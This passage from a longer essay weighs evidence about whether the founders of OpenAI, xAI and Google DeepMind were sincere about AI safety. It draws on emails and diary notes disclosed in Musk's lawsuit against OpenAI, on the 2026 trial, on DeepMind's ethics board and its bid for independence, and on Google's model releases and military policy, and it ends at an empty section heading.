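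They also looked at 59 companies that added their names later. The original signers had taken some risk, since they couldn't know how the public and the stock market would react, while the late signers could see that nothing bad had happened. The original signers had worse records than their peers, and the late signers had about the same records as other companies. If risk were a sign of sincerity, the original signers should have had the better records. The late group is small, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Spence's point that a signal is informative only if it is harder for the insincere to send.

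Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable result in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which investors use to judge companies, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities improved in later years. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ESG scores, but they argue that these scores mostly reward companies for disclosing a lot and do not track violations or emissions.

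Dammann and Lawrence also found that companies that had signed the 2019 statement were slightly more likely than others to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This finding is harder to dismiss, because leaving a country costs money and few people in 2019 could have signed with that decision in mind. Signing may have revealed a little about how a company would act in a crisis, even if it did not reduce how often the company broke the law.

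## The private papers of OpenAI's founders and the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (press release, reposted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, Conn, 2015). In 2024 Musk, by then a competitor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying that purpose. The lawsuit forced the founders to hand over emails, text messages and Brockman's personal notes, so outsiders can now compare the founders' public statements with what they wrote privately.

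The compilation *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* arranges most of the emails and texts by date, along with some that OpenAI published in its defence. Nearly all are between Altman, Musk, Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and Shivon Zilis, who was Musk's go-between with the lab.

### A rival to Google

Altman proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth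 a conversation".

The email is consistent with the warning about superhuman AI that Altman had published on his blog three months earlier. The founders did not tell the public how much they wanted to beat Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would try to create "the first general AI", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. They would decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. To reduce their conflict of interest, researchers would get a stake in Y Combinator but not in what they built. This proposal is decent evidence of a safety motive, since it was a specific rule to stop people profiting from haste. But Altman also had another reason to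 stress safety, because he was asking for help from a very rich man who was already famous for warning about AI.

In the same email, Altman advised waiting to release a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, when he could publish it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Someone who thought regulation was urgent might have released the letter first, although a delay of a few months in 2015 probably mattered little.

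The announcement was partly meant to recruit staff. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on 8 December, as they exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Both drafts promised to spread AI "as broadly as possible", and neither mentioned safety. The published version said that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", so somebody added the qualification in the three days before publication.

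In November, Musk also told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI announced the $1 billion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), it later put Musk's donations to the nonprofit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. Together, those amounts are about a seventh of the announced figure.

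The researchers who joined OpenAI gave up substantial pay. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was offering recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Ian Goodfellow, whom they hoped to hire, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. Accepting less money was evidence that the researchers believed in the mission, though somewhat weaker evidence than the salaries alone suggest. Staff could take their bonus in Y Combinator stock, and Brockman estimated that $125,000 of it might eventually be worth $750,000. The researchers' choice is also little evidence of Altman's or Musk's motives.

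The name "OpenAI" misled many people about what the founders intended. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email warning that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

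In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker working on a *Wired* article about the lab. He proposed to say that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. The founders were therefore willing to tell the public that safety might justify secrecy later, but Brockman's answer didn't mention recruitment as a reason for being open now. Both reasons could be sincere. If Sutskever had only wanted an excuse to keep valuable research secret, he would have had little need to discuss, in a private email to people who already agreed with him, how an unscrupulous developer might misuse it.

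Musk's fear of DeepMind is harder to classify as either concern for safety or rivalry. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman on 22 February 2016, complaining of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was urging Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. A reader commenting on the email archives found it strange that Musk was so afraid of Hassabis, who seems to have ordinary humanist values. Someone who cared only about the outcome would consider Hassabis one of the better people to have in the lead. The fear makes more sense if Musk distrusted anybody else who might build AGI first.

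### The dispute over a for-profit company

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman on 12 July that faster hardware was driving progress, and that with enough of it researchers would probably find the right algorithms. In a timeline of the dispute, OpenAI quotes his estimate that AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk therefore knew about the for-profit idea from the start and supported it.

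The founders disagreed about who would run the company. In September, Brockman told Zilis that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. Musk wrote to Sutskever on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted to appoint four directors, while ordinary shareholders would vote to fill the other three founders' seats. Once the board grew to sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he described as his minimum.

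Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis in August that they had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were flexible about ownership. According to Local News Matters, they proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each.

On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown them that "absolute control" was "extremely important" to him. They added that he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

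They also told Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. These colleagues had negotiated with him in private for weeks and couldn't tell what he wanted. Outsiders who have seen only a few interviews have even less basis for certainty about his motives.

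The most credible part of the email is Brockman and Sutskever's admission that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk's control. They had thought their shares were good enough. They had little to gain from inventing this, although confessing a fault can make the rest of an email more persuasive. If the admission is true, they cared about preventing a dictatorship but let money distract them from that goal for several weeks.

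Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". His anger supports the view that he wanted control, but a donor who feared his charity was about to become somebody else's business would also have been angry.

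The next morning Altman wrote to Musk, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He had a financial reason to favor it. Zilis reported the following day that the for-profit plan had annoyed a donor called Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who sat on OpenAI's board. Altman thought Holden might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

### Brockman's diary

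Brockman kept electronic notes on meetings and his own thoughts, which Musk's side calls a diary. He was writing to himself, so he had nobody to impress, and the notes became the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. The line that received the most attention was "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

News reports disagree about when he wrote it. Fortune (2026) dates it to September 2017, and Local News Matters to August. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that he wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The date matters because in August and for most of September the founders, including Musk, were openly negotiating over shares in a planned company, and anyone might wonder what his share would be worth. If he wrote it after assuring Musk that there would be no such company, the same question would look like evidence of deceit.

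The earlier dates seem more likely, because Fortune quotes Brockman as adding that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and those terms were the subject of the September talks. Whatever the date, Brockman wanted to be very rich. He also wanted independence from Musk, and began the same passage by calling this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

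The entry for 6 November 2017 matters more to the dispute over honesty. By then the for-profit talks had collapsed, and Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to commit to the nonprofit on Musk's terms. Musk's lawyers quoted fragments of the notes in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) published longer extracts beside those fragments, along with notes of a September phone call with Musk.

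| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer notes add |
|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | On the call, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp or C-corp, which are both for-profit companies. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" |
| Brockman and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had said that he could also "be made happy in the non-profit world" |
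| Brockman "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | He planned to tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went |

The lawyers chose fragments that helped their client. OpenAI also chose its extracts, and defended itself in commentary between them. Still, the longer version changes how the third fragment reads. Brockman wrote that if they promised to stay a nonprofit and then formed a B-corp three months later, "it was a lie". He was giving himself a reason not to make the promise. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reported that he had called the nonprofit mission "a lie".

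Another sentence looks no better for OpenAI when read with the notes around it. Brockman expected a nasty fight if OpenAI became a for-profit. He wrote that Musk could then "correctly" complain that "we weren't honest with him", because they had never given up on a for-profit that excluded him. A few lines earlier, Brockman had written, "the true answer is that we want him out."

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*, 2026). She was deciding whether Musk had enough evidence for a trial, so she needed only to find that a jury could reasonably read the notes that way. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff went further, saying the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that the company's leaders had knowingly given false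 assurances (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

Whether Brockman deceived Musk depends on what he said aloud, which the two sides dispute. OpenAI maintains that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never lied. The judge pointed to assurances that both Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018. On 22 September Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure", but six weeks later Brockman wrote down that they wanted something else. They may have changed their minds, or they may have told Musk whatever would keep him funding OpenAI.

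Brockman's mood changed even within the November entry. At one point he was "not feeling so great about all of this". After Musk told him in a meeting that raising such sums was hopeless but that he should try, he called it "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". He also concluded that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI set up a for-profit company without Musk. By then Musk had left of his own accord, and the nonprofit kept control of the new company. Brockman could have told himself that this was different, though his 2017 notes cannot show whether he did.

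### Musk's departure and the capped-profit company

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have raised money by selling a new cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk on 21 January that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it. Musk rejected the idea ten days later, but his stated reason was that OpenAI would lose its credibility. According to OpenAI, the other founders had also lost enthusiasm for it. This may be the clearest instance in the emails of safety staff objecting to a way of raising money, but the emails don't show whether the objection changed anything.

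Musk's main worry was still Google. On 31 January he told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" and that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, Musk's car company, suggested in an email to Musk that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", meaning that profits from self-driving cars would pay for the AI research. Musk, who would have been in charge under this plan, forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February, calling Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

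Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he had written to Musk on 31 January. Musk had similarly said on the September call that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as they changed the structure. Both men evidently thought a good reputation would help OpenAI win, though they may also have wanted to deserve it.

Musk left the board in February. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's growing work on AI. That was true but incomplete. In March, Zilis told Musk that Karpathy was preparing an announcement that might present Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab". The public explanation omitted the fight over control and Musk's belief that OpenAI would fail. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant next to Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed "billions per year immediately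 or forget it".

In March 2019, OpenAI introduced what it called a capped-profit company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times.

The announcement, which Altman sent to Musk before publishing it, said the company had considered becoming a for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". The papers from 2017 are less flattering. They show that the founders wanted a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who would control it. In November 2017, Brockman ranked a B-corp with a suitable control structure first and a well-funded nonprofit second. The public explanation is defensible only if fear of Musk's control counts as fear for the mission, as it probably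 did, at least in part, for Sutskever and Brockman.

Musk's response is awkward for his later lawsuit because he didn't object to the for-profit arm's existence, at least in the emails that have come out. On 11 March 2019 he wrote to Altman, "Please be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm." In October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch." After asking Zilis for advice, Altman told Musk that he agreed "this feels bad", that OpenAI had offered Musk shares, and that he himself had never owned any.

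The written record is missing some of the most interesting discussions. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was happy to discuss fundraising and hardware but would "prefer not to put either of those in email", and suggested talking in person.

### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026, after Gonzalez Rogers refused in January to end it early (order on FindLaw). Musk's two central claims were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by diverting his charitable contributions, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

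Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, a request that either a sincerely outraged donor or a rival trying to remove a competitor could have made. Forgoing such a sum suggests that he cared about the principle, but he would have gained from winning even without receiving any money, because the remedies he sought would have badly damaged xAI's most prominent competitor.

Musk told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations were unconditional and that he had proposed a for-profit himself, provided he controlled it. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He said that Musk had abandoned them and "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.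 Altman's testimony about control fits the 2017 emails, but there Sutskever and Brockman were the main ones making the argument, and they had doubts about Altman too.

Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, roughly thirty times the sum in his diary. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). That was a good question about what Brockman values now, but it is less useful for explaining why OpenAI created a for-profit in 2019, since the company needed capital whether or not its president wanted to be rich. Musk himself had said that OpenAI needed billions a year.

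Everyone who testified about motive had something at stake. Altman and Brockman could have lost their positions, and Brockman could also have lost a fortune. Musk owned a competing company. Zilis, who had carried messages between them and later sat on OpenAI's board, had children with Musk. The witnesses were also explaining decisions from eight or nine years earlier, and most people would remember their reasons as better than they were. The emails deserve more weight than the testimony where the two conflict, because nobody knew in 2017 that a $30 billion stake would depend on what the founders' motives had been.

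The jury learned little about whether safety had guided the founders. When Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Jurors also could not see a text exchange from two days before the trial began, because it was inadmissible. The Next Web reported that Musk had approached Brockman about settling. After Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". The exchange supports OpenAI's claim that Musk was partly out for revenge, though people also make threats during lawsuits they believe in.

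On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows the verdict form, on which the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves at a charity's expense, and no court has done so.

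Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling since. The appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known enough to sue is largely a question of fact.

### Musk's warnings and xAI

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, and his quarrel with Larry Page over the danger ended a close friendship. He told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI existed because Page wasn't taking safety seriously enough. The emails partly support that account. Musk was alarmed by Google's lead from the beginning and gave tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit in which he owned no shares.

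The papers also contain the most direct conflict between Musk's words and his conduct. In April 2016, *The New York Times* asked for his reaction to Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. In a reply for his aide to pass on, Musk wrote that it was wise to ensure that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Seventeen months later, he was demanding more than half the shares and initial control of the company. He offered to let his share of the votes fall to a quarter, but Sutskever and Brockman, who knew him well, doubted that he would give up control.

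On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, though he didn't announce it until July. A pause would have slowed OpenAI but not xAI, which had no model to stop training, and it would have given xAI time to hire people and buy chips. Musk's signature may still have been sincere, and many signatories had no company at all. But he had reason to sign whether he was worried about AI or only wanted to compete, so his signature is weak evidence of either motive.

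Musk gave safety as his reason for starting xAI. He told Carlson that he would build an AI devoted to seeking the truth, which he thought would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them an interesting part of the universe. At xAI's launch he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had sent him nearly the same argument in May 2015, but now OpenAI was one of the companies that someone else needed to beat. Both men may have believed the argument, though each concluded from it that he should start an AI company.

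A better test is whether xAI took more care than the companies Musk criticised, and it took less care in publishing safety evaluations. In 2024 xAI joined other companies in promising governments that it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. It issued a draft in February 2025, said a revised version would follow within three months, and missed that deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent model in the world, without a report on its safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected publicly, and although they worked for competitors, anyone could check their complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directed the Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

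xAI published a safety report on Grok 4 and its finished framework in August, about six weeks after the release. Later that year it published reports for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. The company could have held Grok 4 back until the report was ready, and a delay of six weeks would have been a modest price for a founder who had asked the whole industry to stop for six months.

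## DeepMind's safety conditions and its life inside Google

Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had worried about that too. Before selling to Google in January 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. They made these demands of the company that was about to pay and employ them, so they risked more than a founder does by giving a speech.

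### What the founders wanted

Hassabis, Suleyman and the scientist Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010. An interviewer for Stanford GSB (2026) reminded Hassabis that their plan was to solve intelligence and then solve everything else. Hassabis often gives curiosity as his motive. He describes "a deep desire to better understand the world around us" in a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He also says there that he has always believed AGI would be enormously beneficial "if built and deployed responsibly", a condition he repeats in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

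Hassabis also hoped that DeepMind would be the first company to create AGI. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, says the story centres on this hope. Hassabis had a theory of why this would also be the safe outcome. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about the biography, he hoped to manage the risks by getting the best developers onto a single team, which people sometimes likened to a Manhattan Project. He presumably expected to lead that team. If so, fear of AI and personal ambition would have led him to much the same career, and we cannot tell from his early choices which mattered more.

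Money was also at stake. DeepMind first raised £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from the investor Peter Thiel, who had said his biggest worry was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis also knew he was getting a parent company that "prints cash", as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) puts it. These financial reasons are enough to explain why he sold, but not why he asked for an ethics board.

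### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders depend on interviews and press reports. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wrote within two weeks of the sale that DeepMind had insisted on the ethics board, and asked what the company's founders were so worried about. In January 2015 Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the acquisition terms also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. His first-hand account does not specify who could enforce the ban or whether it would expire.

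Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*. It met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. Both men backed OpenAI later that year. Hassabis was furious, because he had invited them in good faith and they had heard DeepMind's plans. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes a post by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who summarises the board's history as "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned".

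Hassabis gave a more positive account at the time. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he told The Guardian in January 2016, adding that it was an internal board. If Kirsch is right, this was misleading, unless Google had replaced the first board with a group of insiders. Outsiders could not check, since The Guardian had repeatedly asked who the members were and what they discussed, and three years after the sale his remark was still the only on-the-record answer it had received.

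Google had a good reason to exclude outsiders, since two of them had just helped launch a competitor. But an oversight board with secret members and secret meetings puts very little pressure on anyone, because no customer or lawmaker will notice if it stops meeting.

### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to loosen Google's control. The Wall Street Journal revealed in May 2021 that they had held talks with Google about giving their most sensitive research an independent legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* excerpts the report. Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to the Journal's sources, the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful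 as what they were trying to build.

Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would fill most of the seats.

The founders' request for a legal limit on Google's power over DeepMind is better evidence of concern than a speech about extinction. Asking an owner to give up power over a unit it has paid for uses up goodwill that the founders could have used to get bigger budgets or higher pay. They also asked in private, so they weren't seeking public approval. A legal limit would have stayed in force even if the founders had later changed their minds or lost their jobs.

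But founders who simply disliked having a boss would have made the same request. Many people who sell a company come to resent the buyer, and scientists have ordinary reasons to want independence from a business that needs products. Because founders would probably seek independence with or without a safety motive, the request is only modest evidence of one.

A spinout would have taken power from Google and given much of it to DeepMind's managers. An ethics board with real outsiders, or a ban on military work, would have restricted the managers as well. The 2014 conditions are therefore stronger evidence of concern about safety than the longer and more expensive campaign for a spinout that followed. However, the military ban required little sacrifice from a laboratory with no military customers, and it probably helped DeepMind recruit scientists who would have refused to work on weapons.

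Hassabis eventually gave up on formal protections. In remarks that Kirsch quotes, he decided to shift energy from "the trustless negotiation" to "creating real trust", and concluded that "safety isn't about governance structures". He may have learned from experience that a contract is of little use against an owner who controls the budget. His conclusion was also convenient, because he had just lost the argument over governance structures and intended to stay.

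### Caution before and after ChatGPT

In January 2023, Hassabis urged his competitors to be more careful. He said in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* that some AI developers were like experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". AI companies had seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models before ChatGPT, according to *Book review*.

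OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). Hassabis, whose laboratory had recently sought independence, became head of the combined unit, which was now responsible for Google's most important product.

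Whatever restraint Google had shown before ChatGPT ended quickly, which makes it look less like a safety policy. AI had not become safer between November and April, but waiting now meant losing customers. Hassabis may have been just as alarmed throughout, and a month after the merger he signed the one-sentence warning about extinction.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google explained that the release was experimental. It published a card about three weeks later, but several AI governance experts thought it too thin to be much use. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A spokesperson replied that Google was keeping those promises and that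 outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's defence has some merit, because reporting test results late is different from skipping the tests. But members of the public were already using the "experimental" model, so they were exposed to any risks before they could read about them. Hassabis says in his 2026 essay that he wants frontier companies to publish model cards with technical details. He ran Google DeepMind when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and delaying that release by three weeks would have been a small sacrifice for that principle.

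### Calls to slow down in 2026

Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). He blamed the AI race, which he said made it very difficult to slow down alone. Executives rarely volunteer that they are failing at something, so the admission is more believable than his optimism, though blaming the race also excuses him.

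His proposals that year all tried to get around this problem by having everyone act together:

- At a G7 lunch in June, he and Amodei proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. The meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.
- In July he called for a US standards body that would test frontier models and could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary". Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.
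- In September he said that the "direction is correct" in Amodei's proposals for slowing AI, though the details needed refining (Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)).
- In October he told a Dublin summit that the year's break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots" and that bigger ones could follow within a year or two, as The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported.

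Critics thought the July plan was too weak for the danger he described. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that it didn't cover what to do once a model proved dangerous. Eli Tyre, a commentator on AI risk, asked whether it applied to models that a company never releases but uses to build better ones. Both comments appear in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, which still considers the proposal an improvement.

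His timing also has a commercial explanation. In the summer of 2026 Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind gains time if everyone slows down. The proposal may still be sincere, since Hassabis had been asking for safeguards since 2014, when nobody was ahead of him. But Google had less to lose from his calls for restraint in 2026 than a company in the lead would have had.

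The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gave Google an easy chance to support some of what he wanted. French President Emmanuel Macron announced it on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries signed. Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

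Signing would have required little of Google, because the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so Google's absence is weak evidence that it opposes safety measures. Google may have preferred US-led rules, as Hassabis does, and the US government did not sign either. But three of Google's large American competitors signed anyway. Unless Google explains its reasons, the episode mostly shows that a founder's support for common standards does not commit the parent company to them.

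### Who makes the decisions

By November, Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind day to day. On 5 August he had stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". In a memo about the changes, Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work" (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)), three weeks after Hassabis had written that the field was not giving itself enough time.

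Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was then well past its June launch target. Some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was the reason, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean Google was taking the advice in Hassabis's essay. Several leading researchers had already left for competitors.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a public benefit corporation. He told *The New York Times* that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. After 27 years at Google, he knew how hard such decisions were to make there, but he was also promoting a new venture in which Google was investing.

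Google's release dates and its absence from Paris are therefore weak evidence about what Hassabis wants, because he could have worked for a company that did these things whether he feared AI's dangers or was indifferent to them. The things he controls himself are better evidence of his motives, such as what he signs, what he says about Google's decisions, and whether he stays.

Military work is the clearest example. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles, published that year, also ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 Google dropped those exclusions. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition and that companies and governments with shared values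 should work together on national security.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had gathered more than 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition urging Dean to fight the deal. Turner also sent Hassabis a proposal for a review body. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account neglected it until Google had signed. Turner resigned. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", and Turner replied that this was inconsistent with the 2025 post.

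Hassabis could defend himself on narrow grounds. Permission for all lawful uses is not an order for autonomous weapons, and the 2014 ban covered DeepMind's technology, which became harder to separate from Google's after the 2023 merger. He may also have changed his mind about military work as competition with China grew. The 2025 post roughly suggests this, but in that case his principles did change, and he could have said so.

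Hassabis's decision to stay is harder to interpret. If he thinks AGI is only a few years away, he might reasonably judge that he can do more good as Alphabet's chief scientist than by resigning with a clear conscience. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* allows that Pichai may have overruled him. It would have accepted that explanation, but it blames Hassabis for denying that anything had happened. His name on the 2025 post and his claim that nothing had changed are much better evidence about him than the contract, which Pichai could sign without his consent.

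## OpenAI's safety promises and its releases since 2023

Altman has less of an excuse than Hassabis, who can say that Google sets the release dates. Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023. He still has to satisfy investors and keep his staff, but the decision to rush a model out or hold one back is usually his.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

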